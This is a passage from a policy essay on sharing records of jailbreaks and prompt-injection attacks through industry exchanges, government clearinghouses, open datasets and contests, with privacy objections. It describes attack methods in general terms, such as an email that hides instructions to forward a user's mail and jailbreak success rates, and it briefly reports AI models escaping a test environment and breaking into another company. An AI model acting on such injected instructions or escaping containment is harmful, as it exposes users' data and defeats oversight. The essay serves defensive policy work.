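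FLARE-AI will probably bring in more bad reports. Its form can send a mistaken report to a dozen inboxes, and it accepts reports of every sort of flaw, from biased answers to help with weapons. The British agencies that warned about the burden of sorting reports were considering programmes at single companies. Standard fields help a recipient put the reports in order, but somebody still has to run the prompt to check whether a claim is true.

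This is a good argument for a clearinghouse with staff, who could reject a false report once so that twelve companies don't each have to. Checking submitters' identities would also discourage spam. But the clearinghouse would hold a collection of unfixed jailbreaks, which would make it a target for theft. FLARE-AI largely avoids that risk because it stores nothing.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

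A second proposal came from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance on 4 August 2026. The chip maker Nvidia had announced the coalition in July, days after news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance. Contributors from Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

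The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would mainly collect reports from companies about their own failures, whereas a clearinghouse for jailbreaks would mainly take reports from outsiders who had found a weakness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which incident reporting systems differ, and SAFE's goal is learning. The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which has helped airlines learn from mistakes, including those that caused no accident.

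Members would report any case in which an AI system got into somebody else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator began to suspect that the probing was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. A case would still have to be reported if the AI system had mistaken a real company's network for a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* also lists the evidence that members would have to keep: prompts, records of the AI agent's actions, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used.

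A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, Cybersecurity Dive reports. It would send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days if security and legal constraints allowed, and report on its repairs within 90 days.

Under the draft, no single company or part of the industry could control SAFE's findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers. But the draft offers no safe harbour to a company that reports on itself, so a member could file a frank account of its failure within four days and later see the same facts used against it in a lawsuit. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share, though they had not yet had to report anything embarrassing.

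SAFE would cover only part of the jailbreak problem. If an attacker's email tricked an AI agent into breaking into another company's network, the break-in would clearly be reportable, but a conversation where a jailbroken model explained how to make a toxin would not fit any of SAFE's main categories. For the cases it covers, SAFE may have an advantage over a clearinghouse built on software disclosure. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it should never have had. He expects near misses to be the most useful reports, because companies currently have no reason to publish them.

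The proposal has made little visible progress since August. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance has kept growing. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that the company had joined, but it did not mention SAFE.

More seriously, the companies with the most to report are missing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still outside the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although Microsoft belongs to it. Asked whether members would share with rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, conceded that some would wonder whether it was good for their company, and pointed to the large number of participants. The alliance's website lists more than 100 companies, but that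 number doesn't show whether they will share. Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate in Washington about regulation, so it has a reason to value the announcement even if the exchange never opens.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the absent companies, intend to set up an independent body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to a report by The Information that ETV Bharat (2026) summarises in Hindi. Its main job would be to turn the companies' public safety promises into practical standards. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself, and the summary doesn't mention reports from outsiders. SAFA could be well suited to hosting a common grading scale, but at present it is not a clearinghouse.

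### Money and the power to get things fixed

A clearinghouse that graded weapons jailbreaks would need scientists, secure computers and staff available at short notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect developers to fund the bounties, but they give no budget and don't say who would pay for the rest. If the developers paid, the clearinghouse would be publishing figures on how often its funders' safeguards fail, and a company could stop paying after a year of poor results. Contributions fixed several years in advance would reduce that risk, as would money from a government or a charity.

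Like CERT/CC, the clearinghouse would also have no power to order a fix. CERT/CC relies heavily on the prospect of publication, and there is evidence that this works for software. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and three co-authors, who found that disclosure made companies release patches much faster.

The threat of publication is weaker for jailbreaks. When CERT/CC publishes an unpatched software flaw, it helps attackers, but it also lets users protect themselves by switching the product off or changing a setting. People can't do either to a chatbot that someone else is using. A clearinghouse that published a working method for getting weapons advice would endanger the public to punish the developer, so no developer would believe the threat.

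The clearinghouse could still publicize a company's delay in fixing a jailbreak. If it announced that a named company had left a jailbreak of the highest severity unfixed for 90 days, attackers would learn that the jailbreak existed, but not how to find it. The notice would hurt a company that sells itself on safety much more than one that already leaves reports of chemical weapons jailbreaks unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that regulators could base compulsory deadlines on the clearinghouse's records, but only a government could impose them.

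## The case for government-run sharing

Besides setting deadlines, a government could share what its intelligence agencies know about attackers, some of which no company could learn from its own logs. Suppose Anthropic notices a few accounts asking odd questions about laboratory equipment, and OpenAI notices a few others. Neither company has enough to act on, but an agency that knew both groups of accounts belonged to a foreign weapons programme could warn the two companies the same day. American agencies already have a similar duty for ordinary cyberattacks. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires them to share threat data promptly with each other and with private companies, including classified data for people with the right clearance.

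Governments also employ some of the people best able to judge whether an answer is dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic left the testing of its models for nuclear and radiological risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. According to Anthropic's description of the arrangement, quoted on a programmer's blog about jailbreaking and other topics (Willison, 2026), the agency gives the company only high-level results and guidance, to protect secrets. A developer may therefore tell an agency much more than it learns in return.

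A government can also reach companies that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out. It can contact any developer that does business in the country, as well as the banks and hospitals that build on the developers' models.

The last advantage is legal. A company that shares attack records may worry about antitrust law, or about a plaintiff who later uses the records to prove negligence. A legislature can change the law to address these risks, which companies cannot do through a confidentiality contract.

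### The American bodies

The United States has set up or promised several channels for sharing, but none is clearly meant to collect jailbreaks.

The earliest is a playbook that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published in January 2025. It explains how companies in CISA's partnership with industry can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protection they get, and what the agency does with the reports.

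In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Banks, hospitals and water companies already have such centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI centre would probably handle vulnerabilities in AI models, among other threats, so it would suit jailbreaks better than the other American bodies. In February 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quoted CISA's Nick Andersen describing the plan as still a "pre-decisional memo". He knew of no launch date, and the centre does not appear to have opened since.

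Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to set up a separate group later. At the time of that statement, the Forum's members had already been sharing information under their own agreement for almost a year.

CISA's next step was ANCHOR-CI, a system of advisory councils where companies and officials discuss threats to critical infrastructure. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, including one for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors, where AI developers could plausibly belong. The councils have an initial term of two years and replace an older system that the government had dismantled. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, companies valued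 the old system mainly for its liability protection, which the new charter omits. Health-ISAC is the health industry's sharing centre, so it speaks for companies that want the protection back. Still, without that protection, companies lose one of the main reasons to talk to a government rather than to a competitor.

The newest body is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which is not the kind that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies and willing companies. Its job is to coordinate the search for these vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help distribute patches. In July, the White House (2026) launched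 it as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles security flaws that AI helps find in ordinary software, such as a bug in a hospital's database. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more broadly than the order does, as a central place for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats.

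Officials could extend Gold Eagle to jailbreak reports without building much new infrastructure. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle passes vulnerabilities on through VINCE, which also receives reports from FLARE-AI. A jailbreak report can therefore already enter a system the government uses, although nobody has told Gold Eagle's staff to handle such reports.

A wider Gold Eagle would still have weaknesses. It mostly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything, as SC Media points out, so developers could ignore it just as they could ignore a private clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service adds that important developers may decline to take part, that the Treasury didn't specifically request money to run it in the 2027 budget, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The risk of attack would grow if the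 store also held working jailbreaks.

The White House has since set up an AI task force that does not include CISA. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry CISA's absence could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators. A developer with a serious jailbreak to report would have good reason to be unsure whom to contact.

### What the 2015 Act protects

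The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (often called CISA, but distinct from the agency of that name) is the main legal protection for American companies that exchange threat data. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which are information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. The Act's examples include malicious probing, a security vulnerability, and a method of defeating a security control.

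A company that shares an indicator in good faith gets protection from lawsuits over the sharing and an exemption from antitrust law, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Sharing is voluntary, and recipients don't have to act on what they receive. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that the public cannot use freedom of information requests to obtain data shared with the government, and that regulators cannot use that data against companies.

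In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. A law firm cited in Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late* considers this one of the hardest duties under the Act. Removing personal information is easier for a typical indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, than for a long conversation with a chatbot.

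The Act protects companies that share with each other as well as those that share with the government. If the Forum's members can get antitrust protection without giving the government any records, then legal protection is a reason to have a good law, but only a weak reason to let the state hold the data. It is still some reason because, according to CNAS, the Act gives somewhat stronger protection to data sent through official government channels.

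Congress has let the law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. These dates come from *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) in Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that cites CISA's guidance for them. A stopgap measure keeps the protections in force until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend them through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

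A dispute over online speech, largely unrelated to cybersecurity, is holding up a long extension of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long extension only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

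The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change, although the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Most AI developers would be newcomers, because they have never shared attack records with anyone. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

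### Whether a jailbreak is a threat indicator

A jailbreak appears to fit the Act well. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites the legal definition of a security vulnerability, which covers any attribute of software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A safety classifier looks like a security control, and a jailbreak is a way to defeat it.

However, the law defines a security control as something that protects a computer system and its data against tampering, theft and disruption. When a jailbroken model explains how to make a toxin, the computers keep working and no data leaks, but people elsewhere are put in danger. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and a company's lawyer might worry that many jailbreaks fall into that category.

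Prompt injection fits much more easily. If an attacker's email makes an assistant send out its user's private files, the attacker has stolen data from a computer system, and the email's text helps describe how. A jailbreak that produces hacking tools is somewhere in between. It leaves the developer's own system intact but threatens other people's, so a company could reasonably argue that the prompt describes a threat to those systems.

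On this reading, the Act's protection is weakest for chemical and biological jailbreaks, the ones the developers pay researchers to find. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November that experts see doubts about liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. A few extra lines in the renewed Act could remove much of that doubt without creating a new body.

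### The Fable 5 episode

The Fable 5 affair was the first prominent case in which a government learned of a jailbreak before anyone had agreed how serious it was.

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, but it is unclear when they told Anthropic, or when and from whom officials first heard about it. David Sacks says officials warned Anthropic and asked for a fix before taking any formal step. But Anthropic said in its 12 June statement, which Willison reproduces, that the government had provided only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials may have thought a spoken warning was enough while Anthropic was waiting for something it could test.

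At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Willison, who was running a script to check, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

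Senior Anthropic staff, including the heads of its safeguards work and of the team that attacks its own models, were reportedly due to meet the Commerce Department in Washington on 15 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique.

Besides pointing to what other models could do, Anthropic argued that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, came to a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her the White House's report to get her opinion. She said she was not being paid. She said the report described experts using Fable 5 to find and fix bugs, which defenders do every day. She thought the model had worked as intended and that blocking such requests would make it worse at defence. Willison agreed.

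The researchers did get around a safeguard, since Fable 5 had refused a more direct request, even if Anthropic had set that safeguard too strictly. Moussouris described the resulting scripts as tests of whether a repair worked, but such tests often have to trigger the flaw, and an attacker could adapt them to use against anyone who had not yet installed the repair.

The most important consideration, however, is how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. If other models gave the same help freely, it added very little, and taking Fable 5 away from everyone was disproportionate. The public evidence supports Anthropic on this point, although much of it comes from the company or from an expert it gave the report to. The government may have had intelligence that it couldn't publish. Such secrecy is a problem for the strongest argument for government-run sharing, because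 outsiders cannot check the evidence when officials get something wrong.

The dispute may not have been only about severity. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that it might come down to attitude, and to whether everyone felt "safe, secure and happy" instead of dismissed. An anonymous remark proves little, but a company would be right to fear a process in which its attitude affected the outcome.

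The episode shows that a government can get a developer to respond. Anthropic fixed even a finding it considered borderline, whereas Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI got only an automated reply. A private clearinghouse has no comparable influence. But the government went from a warning to a measure that took two products offline, with no agreed severity grades for judging whether, for example, a fix within 30 days would have been enough.

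It also gave other companies a reason to be careful. A developer that sends the government a jailbreak of a rival's model now knows that the rival may have to shut the model down. Some developers may be tempted to report for that reason, and others may stay silent for fear that the rival will retaliate. The 2015 Act's limits on regulatory use are meant to ease such fears, but it is uncertain whether Amazon's report counted as sharing under the Act, or whether those limits would apply to an export control.

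Anthropic, at least, kept working with the government afterwards. Quartz reports that the company promised designated government partners more early access to future models with important national security abilities, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale. But Anthropic had strong reasons to seem cooperative then, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a smaller company would do.

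One remedy is to separate the office that receives reports from the office that can punish. In American aviation, the model for SAFE, NASA receives the confidential reports and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. An AI version would first grade a jailbreak's severity with the affected developer. It would call in officials with stronger powers only if the severity exceeded an agreed level or the developer failed to act.

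### Britain's institute and the duty to report

Britain's AI Security Institute already has some of that separation. It belongs to a government department, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to withdraw one. When its testers get past a company's safeguards, they usually tell the company privately and leave the details out of anything they publish. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described improvements they had made after such tests. Because the institute works with several developers, it is well placed to notice when one jailbreak works on all of them. But it finds most of its jailbreaks itself and does not run a general exchange for the companies' own attack records.

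Compulsory reporting could in principle prevent companies from withholding embarrassing records, but current laws mostly cover harm that has already happened.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Whether a jailbreak would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | Only if it led to such harm |
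| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | A critical safety incident, such as catastrophic harm caused by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only if it led to such harm |
| US federal rule for critical infrastructure, not yet in force | A substantial incident that actually endangers a computer system or its data | 72 hours | A damaging prompt injection probably would; weapons advice would not |

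New York has passed a law similar to California's, with a 72-hour deadline. The federal rule in the last row comes from a 2022 law. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027. It would cover all but the smaller companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so large AI developers would probably have to comply.

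The researcher's discovery of a jailbreak in both Claude and ChatGPT, before any criminal found it, would not trigger any of these duties. Even after a disaster, the developer would report to an authority that has no general obligation to pass the prompt on to other developers. The laws give governments a record of what went wrong, and perhaps a reason to investigate, but they give other companies very little they could use to block the next attack.

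That may change in the United States. On 12 November, the president's task force discussed progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If the standards covered jailbreaks that worked but had not yet hurt anyone, they would go further than any law in the table.

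## The case for open publication

Publishing an attack record lets a start-up with five employees get it on the same day as Google, whereas a closed exchange, a clearinghouse or a government office has to decide who receives it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The original developer cannot add a classifier to copies on other people's computers, so the people who run those copies have to defend them. Most of these people don't belong to any group that shares attack data privately.

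Researchers outside the AI companies need public data too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how well jailbreak detectors hold up as attacks change. Testing on the companies' real traffic would have been most accurate, but privacy restrictions ruled it out, so the researchers built their test from public collections.

Publication also lets other people check a claim. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, found that an attack's measured success depends on the model, the settings, the sample of prompts and the program that judges the answers. Even with identical answers, the result changed when the judging program received a different description of the request. An outsider can therefore learn little from the refusal rates that OpenAI reports for its private set of jailbreaks. Hong and colleagues published 166,200 outputs with the settings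 and the judges' labels, so others can grade the answers again.

Developers also cannot hide failures that have been published. In the Fable 5 dispute, few outsiders could read the report on the jailbreak. By contrast, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is a public report on the results of a prompt injection contest organised largely by Microsoft researchers. Microsoft's own text classifier caught only 60% of the working attacks from the first phase, or 68% after an update, and every other detector in the comparison did better.

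But open publication covers only the data that someone chooses to release. The large public collections come from forums, volunteers and contests, not from the leading developers' own abuse logs.

### Forum posts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered an early collection of 15,140 prompts for *Do Anything Now*, a study named after a well-known family of jailbreaks. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023 and came from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users had attached. Three people checked a sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly. But when Piet and colleagues reused the collection, they found the labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. They wanted only universal jailbreaks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

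The researchers did not seek consent from the owners of the 803 accounts that had posted jailbreaks. Their ethics board did not regard the work as research on human subjects, since the data was publicly available and the researchers had no contact with the people who wrote it. That is reasonable for Reddit, but less so for the 469 jailbreaks that came from Discord servers, which people join through an invitation link. The researchers promised not to identify anyone and to release an anonymised dataset. They also reported their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, but only one had acknowledged the report when they submitted the paper.

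Hong and colleagues have since combined 48 sources into a much larger collection, JailbreakDB. It contains 445,752 jailbreaks, each consisting of a system instruction and a user's message, and about 1.1 million harmless prompts. The total is a poor measure of how many different attacks there are, because combining a few templates with many requests would produce a large number of jailbreaks.

### Chat logs

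To collect WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who let them publish the conversations. Users had to accept an agreement and then confirm their choice before starting. The 2024 release has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar release, has one million conversations from 210,479 users.

Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details from WildChat conversations in at least ten languages. The researchers also replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that stays the same for a given address. They first released the data under a licence from their institute, AI2. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), the licence is now the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which allows reuse with credit.

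Hashes hide an address but still let someone link the conversations that came from it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked conversations this way in a newer release, WildChat-4.8M, to study how people's use of chatbots changes. That purpose is harmless, but a stalker who recognised a person from one conversation could find the others in the same way. After filtering, the study had about 2.5 million conversations running to July 2025. It found huge spikes in activity late in the data, so some of the newest material may not be real conversation.

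The removal of personal details from WildChat was imperfect too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that researchers told the dataset's creators about leftover personal information, and the creators took steps to remove it. They could not remove it from copies that people had already downloaded. User consent is also incomplete, because a user who pastes in a colleague's email cannot agree to publication on the colleague's behalf.

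*Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, points out that WildChat's free access may have attracted sensitive or forbidden requests. That makes it a poor sample of ordinary users but a better source of jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of seven popular jailbreak prompts in it. An automated filter flagged about 6% of users' messages in WildChat, compared with 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Nearly 89% of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual, so the log contains far more erotica than requests for help with weapons.

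### Competitions

Contests avoid most of these privacy problems because people write the attacks for the contest. In HackAPrompt, an early contest from 2023, participants tried to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase. LLMail-Inject, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, was closer to a real attack. Participants wrote emails meant to trick a simulated assistant into sending a message its user had not requested. They knew which defences they faced, and the organisers strengthened those defences for the second phase.

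The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, which contained 208,095 different prompts. The organisers told them in advance that they would publish the submissions. The dataset contains no personal information. Each record gives the model, the defence, the stages that the attack passed and a team number that doesn't identify anyone. Only about 3,000 of the prompts got past the defences and made the assistant send the email.

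Some contests are less open. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the organisers of one rival contest released no attack data, and those of another released only a subset that they described as lower in quality.

### Results without the prompt

Barton-Cooper published only some details of a universal jailbreak he found in September 2025. He tested it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. He published the success rate for each model but described the techniques only in general terms. He sent the full prompt to the affected developers he could reach, and offered a fuller report to other affected developers and to government AI safety institutes.

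The published figures are enough to embarrass a company. With extended reasoning switched off, the jailbreak never fully succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked on 34% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 99% of requests to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These rates come from a single run graded by another AI model, so small differences between companies mean little. Some developers fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing new models without addressing it.

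A small developer gets much less from partial disclosure than from full publication. Barton-Cooper removed parts of the prompt one at a time to see which mattered, but he numbered the parts in public instead of naming them. The developer learns that one part is crucial for most models, but not which technique to block. It can ask him for the details, but then one researcher decides who should get them, without the staff or legal protection that a clearinghouse might have.

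Withholding a prompt also protects people only until someone else has the same idea. Another jailbreaker independently published a prompt built on a similar idea, and it worked on GPT-5.2. But even a few months' delay gives developers time to prepare. Partial publication seems the best choice for a dangerous jailbreak, as long as affected developers can get the prompt quickly.

### Helping attackers

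People copy published jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Users at 531 IP addresses tried "Do Anything Now", which succeeded about 16% of the time, counting a reply as a success if a filter flagged it. The other six popular prompts succeeded 38% to 71% of the time.

Researchers who publish prompts collected from forums give attackers little, because attackers could already find them there. New attacks could help attackers more. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the contest's successful second-phase attacks into 12 families of technique and write 500 new attacks. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. Defenders could use the same method to produce training examples, but a criminal could also use it and would need only one attack that works.

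Coordinated disclosure helps when a developer can fix its model before publication. It doesn't help with an open-weight model, because the old copies stay in use. Someone with a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, but that takes some skill, while anyone can paste in a prompt. It would be hard to justify publishing a working template for weapons advice on these grounds, but a jailbreak that produces only erotica does much less harm. A private collection might leak, but publication guarantees attackers can get the data.

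### Ageing

Shen and colleagues measured how long published jailbreaks last by testing 55 of them on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success | Success of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Without any jailbreak, the November version answered about 42% of the same questions, many of which were about topics such as legal or financial advice. Adding an old jailbreak therefore now worked less well than asking plainly. The model even refused simple sums when the prompt included a jailbreak, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. But slightly rewording the best prompt raised its success rate to as much as 86%.

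The exact wording of an attack seems to become outdated much faster than its technique. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak combined methods that others had already published. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contest's attacks against GPT-5, which OpenAI released later, 22.8% succeeded. Old collections can therefore still help developers find weaknesses after the original prompts have been blocked.

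Detectors also become less accurate as their training data gets older. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of data from 2023, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels largely solved the problem and worked as well as retraining on human labels. The detector seems unlikely to learn its own mistakes while attacks change gradually, but the researchers warn that the method fails against completely new kinds of attack.

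Weekly retraining requires a steady supply of recent prompts. A large developer gets one from its own users, but a small developer may depend on public sources, which can stop adding prompts. JailbreakChat, a website that both Shen's and Piet's teams used, added none after May 2023. A single large release is therefore a poor substitute for regular updates.

### Good scores on public tests

A model trained on a public collection of attack prompts may recognise those prompts without being any better at stopping new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available safety classifiers on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of one IBM classifier fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

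Young suspects that some classifiers had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts also differed in style, since many presented a harmful request as business or research. A classifier that recognised only blunt requests would do badly on them even if it had never seen the public ones. The result is good evidence that public scores can mislead, but weaker evidence that exposure in training is the reason.

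Another problem is that detectors score lower on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, trained detectors on 18 public datasets. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a typical detector scored 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When he kept a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, the score fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

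Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. A detector could therefore do well by learning what each dataset looked like, for instance that anything laid out like an office email was harmless. Several standard remedies did not solve the problem. Fomin could discover it only because so many datasets were public, and other developers can now repeat his test.

LLMail-Inject revealed a similar weakness in Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Fewer than 5% of the attacks in older public tests succeeded against it, compared with 32% of the contest's attacks. Now that those attacks are public too, developers could train a later model on them, and it could score well without being much safer. Developers who train on public data therefore need new tests, which someone has to keep secret until the models have been evaluated.

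## The case for keeping user data with the developer that collected it

A closed exchange, a clearinghouse, a government office and open publication all take attack records out of the company that collected them, and some people object to the records leaving at all. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash or a divorce has decided to tell OpenAI, but not Google or Meta, which may already hold her emails or photographs and could connect them with what she wrote.

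Many of the people in these records are also innocent, because classifiers flag harmless requests as well as attacks. A developer that shares everything its classifiers flag also shares those harmless conversations, with a label suggesting that the writer is an attacker. The label could harm the writer more than the contents of the conversation, since a second company might close her account because of it without her knowing why.

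A pool of private conversations would also attract people who want it for other purposes, such as police officers looking for drug dealers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have reportedly already used the Forum to detect companies that copy their models.

### Who makes this argument

European data-protection authorities have argued most carefully for keeping such data under control. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a case that reached the EU's highest court, the EDPB warned that if replacing names with codes were enough to make data anonymous, organisations could share it, publish it and send it abroad without restriction under privacy law, according to the judgment as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria.

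The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act because they feared companies would use it to pass personal data to intelligence agencies. In Europe, the privacy group noyb is fighting a plan to make it easier for AI companies to use personal data. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

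Business customers mostly make this case through their contracts. A law firm has a duty of confidentiality, so it may insist on zero data retention before its staff can use a chatbot. If privacy rules stop a company from moving a prompt between its own services, as in the example from Gill and colleagues, the company will struggle to justify sending that prompt to a competitor.

These groups' objections apply to any pool of personal data, and jailbreaks are not their main concern. The objections don't rule out sharing the technical part of an attack. A developer can also use privacy as an excuse to avoid admitting an embarrassing failure.

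### An attack hidden in an email

Suppose Ana, who lives in Madrid, connects an AI assistant to her personal email and asks it every morning to summarise new messages. One day her inbox contains a message from her sister about a cancer diagnosis, a note from a friend about money, and a delivery notice from a stranger. The stranger has hidden instructions in the notice for the assistant to forward Ana's mail. A safety classifier catches the attempt, and the developer saves a record.

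The record contains Ana's request and all three messages, because the model was reading them together. The attacker wrote only a small part of it and used a throwaway address, so the record probably reveals least about the attacker. The rest is about Ana, her sister and her friend. The sister and friend may not have accounts with the developer or know that a model read their messages.

Suppose Ana's neighbour Luis types a jailbreak into his own account to get instructions for a nerve agent. That record is mainly about Luis, who wrote the prompt and accepted terms of service that forbid it. His claim to privacy is weaker than Ana's, though he still has one. He may be a novelist, or he may have pasted in someone else's message.

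However, private data is easier to remove from Ana's record than from Luis's. The developer can share only the delivery notice, which another company can use to test its own assistant. Luis's attack may run through a whole conversation, so a recipient might need all of it to understand what happened. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to withhold the rest of Ana's inbox but a weak reason to withhold the delivery notice. If the injection works, though, the developer cannot prove how much harm it did without showing what the assistant sent, which is Ana's mail.

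### The email under European law

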